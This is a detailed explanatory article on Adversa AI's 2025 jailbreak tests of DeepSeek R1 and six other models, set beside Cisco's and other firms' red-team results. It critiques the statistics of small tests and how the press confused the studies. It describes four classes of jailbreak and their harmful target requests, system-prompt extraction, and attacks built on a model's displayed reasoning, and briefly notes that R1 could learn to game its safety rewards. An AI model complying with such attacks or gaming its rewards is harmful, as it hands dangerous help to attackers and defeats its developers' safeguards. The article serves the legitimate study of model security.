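# Adversa AI's 2025 jailbreak tests of DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models

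## What is Adversa AI, and how did it test DeepSeek R1?

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later Adversa AI, a security firm that attacks AI systems for paying clients, published a short post, *DeepSeek Jailbreak's* (2025), reporting that four known ways around a chatbot's refusals all worked on R1. On 4 February the firm published *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025), which compared R1 with six other models. Adversa had first used the same method in April 2024, on seven chatbots of the previous generation.

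### The model and the stir it caused

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced this type of model to the public in September 2024 with o1-preview. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how DeepSeek built R1. The team started with an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a set format, but did not constrain the content of its reasoning. During this training, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so for R1 the team added training on readable reasoning and ordinary writing.

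Safety training came in the last of these rounds. The team labelled 106,000 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, trained a separate model to tell them apart, and used its scores to reward R1 for safe reasoning as well as safe answers. Rewards of this kind were used only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because the team found that the model could learn to game them over a longer run. DeepSeek therefore did train R1 to refuse some requests, and jailbreaks try to get around those refusals.

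R1 drew attention mainly for its performance, open licence and low price, and little of that attention concerned safety. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1 and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, along with six smaller distilled models trained on R1's outputs. VentureBeat reported that R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $2.19 per million output tokens, roughly one twenty-seventh of o1's $15 and $60. Over the next weekend DeepSeek's app overtook its rivals in Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of its kind in US stock market history, according to heise online's *DeepSeek hype*. Fortune (2025) put the fall in Nvidia's share price at 17% and described a wider sell-off as investors began to doubt the lead of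 American AI firms. Adversa published its post four days after Nvidia's fall, when interest in DeepSeek was high.

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source". The narrower term is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download, run and modify the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, has 671 billion parameters. Most people who tried R1 that January used DeepSeek's website or app rather than downloading the model. There, the company runs the model and can add its own checks.

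### Guardrails, jailbreaks and red teaming

Those checks are one kind of guardrail, meaning any safeguard against harmful output. A developer can train a guardrail into the model, as DeepSeek did with its safety rewards, or add one around the model as a filter on inputs or outputs. The difference matters for an open-weight model because a person who downloads R1 gets the trained-in refusals but none of the filters on DeepSeek's servers. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction in their own safety assessment, rating the bare model's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much higher with DeepSeek's "risk control system" in place.

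A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks can work on R1, and that the answers may be more workable because the model reasons better. Other models were vulnerable too. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. One working jailbreak is therefore very little evidence about a model of that period. How much effort it took and how many other models resisted the same attempt are more informative.

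Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In conventional software security, companies have long paid people to break into their systems before someone else does. Attacks on a language model usually consist of text typed into a chat window. This makes testing easy to start but hard to finish, because the number of possible wordings is unlimited.

### The firm and its people

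As of late 2026, Adversa AI sells red teaming as a service, along with a product that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. It advertises that its team can break any frontier model in under four hours. Each of its DeepSeek posts ends by inviting the reader to book a demonstration of its red-teaming platform. The firm has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, though that is no reason to think it invented its results. It chose the attacks, ran them and graded the answers itself, with no mention of an outside check.

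The byline on both posts is "admin". Alex Polyakov, the firm's founder and its chief executive at the time, spoke for the firm. Polyakov is now chief technology officer, and Daniel Rubinstein is chief executive. In remarks to WIRED that Futurism repeated, Polyakov called DeepSeek one more example of how "every model can be broken" with enough effort. That claim is milder than the headlines of those weeks, and it fits Polyakov's record. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Polyakov got it to write phishing emails and support violence within a couple of hours, according to SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*.

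Eugene Neelou co-founded Adversa and was its chief technology officer before Polyakov. Adversa AI (2022) gave him both titles in December 2022, when it described itself as an Israeli startup, and Analytics Insight's *Eugene Neelou CTO, Adversa AI* still listed him there in a 2023 list of influential technology chiefs. By 29 September 2025 he was head of AI security at Wallarm (2025), which sells protection for the interfaces through which programs exchange data. None of these sources dates his departure from Adversa, which presumably came between the 2023 profile and September 2025. The R1 tests took place in that period, but nothing connects him to them. Wallarm also published a separate DeepSeek jailbreak, covered in SC Media's *New DeepSeek jailbreak discovered as attacks analyzed*, which could be confused with Adversa's work.

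### Four kinds of attack

Adversa sorts jailbreaks by the property of the model they exploit. It names three basic approaches, as well as combinations of them, and estimates that there may be hundreds of individual techniques.

A linguistic attack puts a harmful request inside a role, a story or another form of social persuasion. It can work because a model learns both to go along with the user's framing and to refuse harmful requests, and a strong enough framing can lead it to comply instead of refusing.

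A programming attack presents the request as a coding task. Models learn to refuse mainly from requests in plain prose, and they do not always refuse the same content in another form, even though they still understand it.

Adversarial attacks use unusual strings of text, often found by computer search, that mean little to a human reader. They can work because the model acts on numerical representations of the text. An odd string's representation may be close to that of a forbidden word, or the string may change the representation of the whole input enough that the model answers instead of refusing. Researchers knew long before chatbots that altering a few pixels could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *A2AS*, a proposal for securing AI agents, that the first attacks on machine learning are more than twenty years old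 and that there is still no defence with guarantees.

A mixed attack combines approaches, and it can get through because a safeguard that recognises one disguise may miss the same request under two.

For R1 the firm took one example of each and paired each with a different harmful request:

| Attack | Where the example came from | Subject of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | A lesser-known variant of a famous role-play jailbreak | Making a bomb |
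| Programming | Adversa's own research team | Extracting an illegal psychedelic drug |
| Adversarial | A recent research paper, which the firm did not name | Breaking into a government database |
| Mixed | Adversa's own, public for almost two years | Hot-wiring a car |

Adversa AI sensibly avoided the famous role-play prompt. A developer may have trained its model on that exact text or filtered it, and a refusal would then show only that the developer had blocked one well-known wording. Adversa AI also wrote that it wanted to show how an application reacts to different approaches, not to find new attacks. The test therefore required little skill from the attacker. The mixed example was circulating before most of the models in the 2025 comparison existed, and a developer who tested against published jailbreaks could have found it.

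Pairing each attack with a different request is harder to defend, because the kind of attack and the subject changed together. If a model refuses the drug request disguised as programming but explains how to hot-wire a car, it may be better at recognizing harmful requests disguised as code, or it may treat car theft as less harmful. This ambiguity hardly matters for a model that fails every test, but it does for one with mixed results, as most models had in 2024.

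### The 2024 study

The test design comes from Adversa AI's *LLM Red Teaming*, which the firm published on 2 April 2024. The firm tried the same four kinds of attack on seven chatbots and gave a point for each one that worked.

| Chatbot | Linguistic | Programming | Adversarial | Mixed | Successful attacks out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
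| Microsoft Bing | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Google Gemini | No | Yes | No | Partial | 1.5 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Mistral Le Chat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| xAI Grok | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |

The mixed attack worked best, and only Llama resisted it completely. The adversarial attack failed on all seven chatbots, but that is little reassurance, because the firm had used the best-known example of its kind and suspected that every chatbot caught it for that reason. ChatGPT returned an error instead of refusing, which the firm took as a sign that an external filter had blacklisted this particular text and might well let a different adversarial string through.

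By 2025, Adversa AI reported, filters usually caught the old string before it reached the model, so the company used the newer one from the unnamed paper instead. A red team is right to make that change, since a real attacker would. But the 2024 and 2025 scores therefore come from different tests, and comparing one model's 4 out of 4 in 2025 with another's 2 out of 4 in 2024 doesn't show that chatbots were getting weaker.

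Adversa AI's grading in 2024 was loose. The firm counted Gemini's thin answer to the programming attack as a full success because the chatbot had at least not refused, but it awarded only half a point for another thin answer, to the mixed attack. It gave no rule for distinguishing them. The scale has only four steps, so half a point determines whether Gemini ranks level with ChatGPT or above it.

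Grok answered the bomb question without a jailbreak, so the firm tested the attack on a more extreme request that Grok did refuse. In the programming test, Grok also did not treat the drug question as off limits, so the firm moved to harsher requests and asked several follow-up questions before it counted a success. Grok and Mistral both scored 3 out of 4, but Grok was tested on harder requests, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

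The episode also shows why testers should first make the request without a jailbreak. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the jailbreak overcame a refusal or the model would have answered anyway. Adversa did this with Grok in 2024, at least for the linguistic attack, but it reported no such check for R1 in its 2025 posts.

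## What did Adversa find, and how much can four attacks show?

All four attacks worked on R1. In its post of 31 January 2025, Adversa AI gave an example of each and singled out the programming attack, which produced more detailed instructions for extracting the drug than the firm had seen from any model before. It concluded that R1 may have had less safety work than its American counterparts. The firm tested no American model for that post, so it had offered little evidence for this conclusion until the comparison came out four days later.

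Alex Polyakov, then the firm's chief executive, made stronger claims in the press. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that he told WIRED every method had worked flawlessly and many of the jailbreaks had been public for years. "Years" overstates the age of these four attacks. Adversa says only the mixed attack is almost two years old. It had used the linguistic and programming attacks in its April 2024 study, ten months earlier, and the adversarial attack came from a recent paper.

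In *DeepSeek Lacks Filters When Recommending Questionable Tutorials*, Salman credited Adversa with 50 tests of R1, far more than the firm had run. The 50 prompts came from a separate study that Cisco published that week.

### The seven-model comparison

For the post of 4 February the firm tried the same four kinds of attack on R1 and six other models.

| Model | Developer | Linguistic | Programming | Adversarial | Mixed | Successful attacks out of 4 | Adversa's security tier |
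|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | No | No | No | No | 0 | High |
| o3-mini | OpenAI (US) | No | No | No | No | 0 | High |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | No | No | No | No | 0 | High |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | Alibaba (China) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | Low |
| Gemini Flash 2 Thinking | Google (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Very low |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Very low |
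| Kimi 1.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Very low |

Adversa AI warned that this was not an exhaustive ranking. The tiers are certainly more fine-grained than the evidence supports. Qwen ranks above R1 only because it resisted the adversarial attack, and that attack is one of two for which the firm's text and table do not match.

Adversa writes that the adversarial attack worked on four models, but its table lists three. It writes that the programming attack worked on two, R1 and Qwen, but the table lists four. The text must be wrong about the programming attack, because a few lines later Adversa gives an example of it working on Gemini. It gives no example of that attack working on Kimi, the fourth model the table lists for it. The post includes examples of ten of the table's fifteen successes, including all four on R1, and none of its thirteen failures.

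These are probably slips in a hurried blog post, but they affect the ranking. If the programming attack did not work on Kimi, Kimi drops to 3 out of 4. If Qwen was the missing fourth model in the adversarial test, Qwen rises to 4. If both are true, the two models swap tiers. R1 scores 4 out of 4 either way.

The post's title describes a comparison of reasoning models, but two of the seven tested may not be reasoning models. Adversa itself was unsure about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built Qwen 2.5 Max, said it trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens and then refined it with selected examples and human feedback. This was the usual way to make a chatbot at the time, and it differs from the training on checkable problems that made R1 a reasoning model. Among the other five models, none of the four attacks worked on o1 or o3-mini, and all four worked on R1, Kimi and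 Gemini. Such different results don't support any general claim that reasoning makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak.

### Attempts and grading

Neither post gives the models' settings, the number of attempts or the rule for counting an answer as a success, and neither does the April 2024 study that both cite for the method. Adversa AI doesn't say whether it used DeepSeek's own website or app, but its description of R1 as a "chatbot" suggests that it did. If so, it tested the model together with any filters DeepSeek ran there.

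The most serious gap is the missing number of attempts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If an attack works with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose four attacks each work a quarter of the time. The chance that all four succeed is 1 in 256 if each is tried once, but about a third if each is tried five times, and a tester could report "four out of four" in either case.

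Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured how large this effect can be. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, some of them fairly innocent, and sent them without a jailbreak to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat. The earlier study had obtained answers to 31% on the first try. With 50 tries per request and the model's word choice set to be very random, Chouldechova and colleagues obtained answers to 83%. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%. The two teams graded answers slightly differently, but repeating the request seems to have worked almost as well as the best jailbreak.

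Adversa reports the number of attempts for only one result, Gemini's drug instructions, which took two requests. Every other success may have come on the first try. But if the testers retried Gemini after a refusal and didn't retry o1, that would explain part of the difference between the two models' scores.

Grading errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems. The grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it counts more failed attacks as successes on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The researchers also warn that the odd strings in some adversarial attacks may make a model ramble, and that a grader can mistake the rambling for compliance. This mistake is a concern for Adversa's adversarial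 test, in which the firm asked for a strategy for breaking into a government database. A vague answer can look much like a useful one, and Adversa reported no check on whether any of the answers would work.

### The arithmetic of four attacks

Suppose the firm tried each attack once, graded every answer correctly and drew its four attacks at random from all the jailbreaks people might use. How much would R1's score then show about its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a compliant answer?

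If the true attack success rate is p, the chance that all four attacks succeed is p⁴. At a rate of 80% that chance is 41%, so four attacks would often all succeed, as they did on R1, even against a model that resists one attack in five. At 40% the chance is 2.6%. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes rates that would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval for R1 runs from about 40% to 100%. For o1, where none of the four attacks succeeded, it runs from 0% to about 60%.

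| Attacks that worked | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0–60% | 0–49% |
| 3 of 4 | 19–99% | 30–95% |
| 4 of 4 | 40–100% | 51–100% |

The usual formula for error bars is useless here because it relies on variation in the results. R1's four results were identical, so the formula puts its rate at exactly 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out this flaw and recommend other methods for small tests. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice and prefer the one Edwin Wilson devised in 1927, shown in the last column. The choice matters more than it should, because the ranges for R1 and o1 overlap by 20 percentage points with the exact method but do not quite overlap with Wilson's.

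Testing more prompts narrows the range. By the exact method, Cisco's 50 successful attacks out of 50 put R1's rate on that test at 93% or higher. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* reported that Cisco's figure for o1-preview, the forerunner of o1, was 26%. A model with that rate would resist four out of four randomly chosen attacks 30% of the time, so o1's resistance to all four of Adversa's attacks is no reason to think it much safer than Cisco's figure suggests.

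The results for all seven models together are better evidence than any single score. In the table, the linguistic, programming and mixed attacks all worked on the same four models, and the adversarial attack worked on three of those four. If luck alone decided which models each attack broke, the results would match this closely about once in 10,000 times. Something other than luck separated R1, Qwen, Kimi and Gemini from the other three. Those three may have had better training or better filters, or the testers may have tried harder on some models than on others.

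The same pattern makes the intervals for each model less reliable. They assume four independent results, but the attacks almost always gave the same result on a given model, so the second, third and fourth added little information to the first. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

### Why hand-picked attacks support even less

Adversa picked attacks it knew, and its choices favoured ones that work. It kept the three that had succeeded on at least two chatbots in 2024 and replaced the adversarial attack, which had failed on all seven. Because Adversa chose the attacks partly for their past success, their success rate doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks in general succeed, and a confidence interval can't correct for this. Nobody could draw a random sample of jailbreaks instead, because there is no complete list of them.

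The comparison between models is more reliable because the firm used the same attacks on all seven, but the choice of attacks still skews it a little. The mixed attack had worked on ChatGPT and Claude in 2024, yet it failed on the OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2025. The two companies may have made their models more resistant in general, or they may have trained them against that specific text. DeepSeek's chatbot had only just become popular and far fewer people had tried to break it, so a test made of old jailbreaks partly measures how long a company has been dealing with them.

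Researchers have since run much larger tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Adversa's *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* (2026) covers more than 3,500 attempts on ten OpenAI models. A new attack in that study had a success rate of 60% on GPT-5.4 and 0% on the older GPT-5.

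### What a single success proves

One successful attack proves that a guardrail can fail, no matter how the tester found it or how many other attacks failed first. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming, which they call an "existence proof", and criticize comparisons of rates instead. If Adversa graded the answers correctly, and R1 would have refused the plain requests, then R1's guardrails could fail in at least four ways. One of them had been public for almost two years when DeepSeek released the model. A company considering R1 for a product its customers would use would want to know that, whatever the overall rate.

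A score of 4 out of 4 establishes a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less. o1's score of 0 out of 4 shows only that it refused four prompts when Adversa tried them. A fifth might have worked, so the score can't establish that o1 has no weakness.

Adversa's September 2025 report on K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, was also an existence proof. Attackers could learn about the model's safeguards from the reasoning it displayed and use that knowledge to get past them, according to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*.

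### The contrast between American and Chinese models

Adversa presented its comparison as the United States against China, and suggested that new Chinese reasoning models may have had less safety refinement than American ones. The totals seem consistent with this, since attacks succeeded in 11 of 12 tests on the Chinese models and in 4 of 16 on the American ones.

But Google's Gemini accounted for all four of those American failures. It did as badly as R1 and worse than Qwen. With so few models, the national difference could also be chance. Three scores picked at random from the seven would equal or exceed the Chinese models' total of 11 in 4 of the 35 possible combinations, or about 11% of the time.

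Adversa AI attributed Gemini's score to its stage of development. Google still called the model experimental and had not added it to the public Gemini app. Adversa thought this was probably because safety testing was still under way. It may be right, but it offered no evidence.

Two weeks later, on 18 February 2025, Adversa AI reported in *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* that every jailbreak approach had worked on another American model, Grok 3, the new model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Tangermann, in *Researchers Find Elon Musk's New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*, gave the result as three out of four. The firm's post includes examples of linguistic, programming and adversarial attacks but not of a mixed one. Perhaps the mixed attack failed, and "every approach" meant the three basic ones. Both counts would then be correct, but the firm would have left out the one attack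 that Grok 3 resisted.

The Grok test also differed from the earlier one. Adversa used the linguistic attack to ask Grok about a bomb, the drug and getting rid of a body, but for R1 it had reported only the bomb request. It also did not identify the jailbreak it used. Grok's score therefore does not belong in the same table as the other seven, but it is still a poor result for a prominent American model.

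In its Grok post, Adversa repeated its earlier sentence about safety refinement almost word for word, but changed "U.S. counterparts" to "competitors". Polyakov kept the national contrast, telling Tangermann that Grok 3's safety was "on par with Chinese LLMs". That contrast holds only if Grok 3, an American model, is grouped with the Chinese ones.

In the same remarks, Polyakov gave a more promising explanation: developers of new models were putting speed ahead of security. Haste could explain the results for R1, Kimi, Qwen, Gemini and Grok 3, but not for o3-mini, which was also brand new when Adversa tested it and resisted all four attacks.

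The results are easier to understand when grouped by company. Among the American developers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted everything Adversa tried, while Google's and xAI's gave way to most or all of it, as did the three Chinese companies' models. Most likely, OpenAI and Anthropic had put more work into resisting known jailbreaks. Even that work has limits. When Cisco (2026) tested newer models with attacks spread over several messages, every model, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, gave way to some of them, and the lowest success rate against any model was 7.89%.

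## Did Cisco and other testers find the same weakness?

R1 gave Cisco's researchers harmful answers to all 50 of their requests, the worst result of the six models they tested. By mid-February 2025, at least six more security firms had reported getting past R1's safeguards, and DeepSeek's own figures are consistent with those reports. The weakness was real, but its cause is less clear. Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods were to blame doesn't fit Cisco's own results well.

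### The Cisco test

Cisco published its test on 31 January 2025, the same day as Adversa's first post. The researchers came from Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, and from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that tried to find a jailbreak for each. An attack counted as successful if the program found a jailbreak that worked. They used software to look for refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

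The team ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks the most likely next word instead of drawing one partly at random. The same text should then get the same answer each time, which removes most of the chance variation that affects Adversa's scores. The setting doesn't limit how many different texts the attacking program may try, and Cisco didn't state a limit. In a later roundup, Cisco (2025) described follow-up work in which the attacking program uses feedback from the target model to improve its attempts. If the R1 test worked similarly, its rates measure how many requests succeed after repeated attempts, and a single attempt would succeed less often.

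| Model | Reasoning model, according to Cisco | Requests answered, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 50 | 100% |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | No | 48 | 96% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | No | 43 | 86% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 32 | 64% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 18 | 36% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Yes | 13 | 26% |

Cisco wrote that R1 contrasted "starkly" with other leading models, which had shown at least partial resistance. Llama refused two of the 50 requests, and R1 refused none. If each of those two refusals had been equally likely to come from either model, both would have come from Llama one time in four, so the test gives little reason to think R1 is weaker than Llama. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

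### Do the results fit Adversa's?

All four of Adversa's attacks failed on o1, while Cisco's program succeeded on 26% of requests to o1's predecessor, o1-preview. At that rate, o1 had a 30% chance of resisting all four attacks by luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted all four, and at Cisco's 36% success rate against it, the chance of that was 17%. The chance of both models resisting every attack was only about 5%, which makes luck a less plausible explanation for the two results together.

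More likely, the two teams measured different things. Adversa tried fixed prompts, while Cisco's program could search for wording that suited each request. A model can resist a few known prompts and still fail when a program searches for others that work.

Adversa's result for o3-mini, which also resisted all four attacks, is harder to reconcile with other tests. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, a study that Cisco partly funded, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 810 jailbreak prompts on five models. The prompts succeeded 56.6% of the time against o3-mini and 73.9% against R1. A model with o3-mini's rate would resist four randomly chosen attacks only 3.5% of the time, so its result in Adversa's test probably depended heavily on which four attacks Adversa picked, or on how strictly each team graded the responses. R1 still did worse than o3-mini, but the gap was much smaller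 than in Adversa's test, where all four attacks worked on R1.

### The other early tests

KELA, which sells intelligence on cybercrime, published first, on 27 January. Fortune (2025) quoted its finding that R1 was "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, including to an attack that gives the model an evil persona. Enkrypt AI compared R1 with several rivals, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*. Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, reported on 18 types of jailbreak. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. Holistic AI's *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) compared R1 with o1. In its report on Cisco, *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini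 in AI Jailbreak Test*, SecurityWeek mentioned that Wallarm's researchers had used a jailbreak to extract DeepSeek's system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern a chatbot's behaviour.

| Tester | What it sells | Version named | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | Cybercrime intelligence | R1 | Jailbreaks in many scenarios | Worked; no rate |
| Enkrypt AI | AI safety and compliance platform | R1 | Harmful output compared with o1 | 11 times as likely |
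| Qualys | TotalAI, a security platform | Distilled, Llama 8B | 885 jailbreak attempts | 58% worked |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' security products | Distilled, one of the largest | Three methods, each spread over several messages | All three worked; no rate |
| Holistic AI | AI governance platform | R1 | 37 jailbreak prompts | 25 worked (68%); none on o1 |
| Wallarm | Security for program interfaces | DeepSeek's hosted service | Extraction of hidden instructions | Worked; DeepSeek fixed the flaw |

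Qualys and Unit 42 tested distilled models instead of R1 itself, and a company can learn little about the full model from results for these smaller ones. The filters on DeepSeek's own servers were a reason to expect the web-hosted versions to respond differently, although Unit 42 wrote that it had no reason to believe they would. AppSOC, another security firm, ran 6,400 tests on what ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025) called only "a version of" R1. Wallarm's finding concerns a different failure, leaking hidden instructions rather than explaining how to build a bomb.

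Holistic AI's audit is the most useful of these tests because it also covered requests without a jailbreak. Its 237 prompts included 37 jailbreaks, 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless questions on similar subjects. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25 of the jailbreaks but to only two of the other 200 prompts, compared with five for o1. R1 was therefore about as safe as o1 on the requests without jailbreaks, but this doesn't necessarily hold for every kind of request. On a much broader set of 5,694 harmful prompts without jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues judged only 51.6% of R1's answers safe, compared with 70.1% of o3-mini's.

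All these firms sell something that a worried customer might buy. Cisco's post recommended third-party guardrails and mentioned its own product, and Bachwani's ended by offering a 30-day trial. Such firms have a reason to publish alarming results and withhold dull ones. DeepSeek has the opposite incentive, which makes its own test valuable. For the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers randomly combined 2,232 jailbreak instructions with questions from their safety test. The share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 9.0% to 12.1% for o1.

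### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Cisco's 100%, Holistic AI's 68% and Qualys's 58% are not directly comparable, because the testers used different requests, attacks and graders. Chouldechova and colleagues call comparisons of this sort "apples-to-oranges". The testers also counted different things. Qualys counted successful attempts, while Cisco counted requests for which its program found any working jailbreak. If each attempt on a request worked 58% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would obtain an answer to 98.7% of requests. The same model could therefore score 58% by Qualys's count and nearly 100% by Cisco's.

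Enkrypt's ratio doesn't show how often either model failed. "Eleven times as likely" could mean 11% against 1% or 88% against 8%, and a buyer would feel very differently about the two. In Cisco's test, R1's rate was just under four times o1-preview's, and in Holistic AI's audit, R1 gave a little over five times as many unsafe answers as o1. These ratios don't contradict one another, because they depend on how hard the requests and attacks were.

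Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable. Adversa, Cisco, Enkrypt, Holistic AI, Zhou and colleagues, and DeepSeek itself each compared R1 with an OpenAI reasoning model under attack or on harmful requests, and R1 did worse every time.

### How the press merged two studies

Like Salman at Wccftech, 9to5Mac credited Cisco's 50 requests to Adversa. Its article, *DeepSeek will help you make a bomb and hack government databases*, reported that Adversa had tried 50 jailbreak techniques, all successfully, and then quoted WIRED on the 50 prompts as though WIRED were describing the same work. The confusion probably began because WIRED had published both the Cisco figure and remarks by Adversa's Alex Polyakov.

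The slip would lead a reader to conclude that 50 techniques all worked, when Adversa had tested four attacks and Cisco one automated method.

Other reports named the right firm but left out context. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) compared R1 only with o1-preview, the best performer. Gizmodo also reported Llama's 96% attack success rate, without which R1 looks like an outlier. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* wrongly gave Claude the same 26% as o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the correct figure for Claude, 36%.

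*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the telecoms company China Unicom, treats the two studies as separate and lists Adversa among several firms that had found serious weaknesses in R1. However, its reference list swaps the titles of Adversa's and Enkrypt's posts. The paper cites Adversa's results without repeating the test, so the citation adds no evidence.

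### Did cheap reasoning training weaken R1's safety?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, including reinforcement learning, step-by-step self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its test could not show this, because the six models differed in maker, size, data and safety work as well as in training method. The scores don't support the suggestion either. The two reasoning models had the best and worst results, and Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model from the far richer Meta, did almost as badly as R1. Cisco's own post describes distillation as a way to make smaller models from the large one, so it can hardly explain a weakness in the large one. A reader commented under the post that DeepSeek had perhaps just put little emphasis on safety.

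A fairer comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek, Zhou and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all compared the two, and *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared R1 with its non-reasoning version across 35 kinds of attack.

| Source | Measure | R1 | Non-reasoning version | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 85.9% | 36.4% | Non-reasoning |
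| Zhou and colleagues | Successful jailbreaks | 73.9% | 84.6% | R1 |
| *Weakest Link in the Chain* | Successful attacks | 34.9% | 39.1% | R1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Safe answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 14.6% | Non-reasoning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Refusals of risky questions in Chinese | 67.6% | 59.8% | R1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Risky content identified correctly in Chinese | 71.4% | 84.2% | Non-reasoning |

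The results split evenly, but R1 did worse in the comparison with by far the largest gap. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. Young (2025) suggests in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* that such conflicts may arise because studies that find reasoning harmful often use attacks aimed at the reasoning itself, while studies that find it helpful use general ones. This can't fully explain the conflict, because DeepSeek attached general jailbreak instructions to ordinary test questions and still got the worst result for R1.

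Reasoning seems to make a failure more serious. Zhou and colleagues took the harmful requests that both R1 and V3 had answered and used two scoring models to rate how helpful the answers were. R1's answers generally scored higher, which fits Adversa's remark that R1's drug instructions were the most detailed it had seen. Success rates don't measure how helpful a harmful answer is.

#### More reasoning at the time of the answer

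Several teams have tested whether a model becomes safer when it reasons for longer before answering. Their results are only indirect evidence about Cisco's claim, because turning reasoning off does not undo a model's training. Young tested ten models with 100 harmful requests each, using automated attacks spread over several messages. The attacks succeeded on 97% of requests with Kimi K2 and 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture. Young attributes the lower rate to the reasoning mode, but lists the two as separate models, and differences in their training may explain part of the drop.

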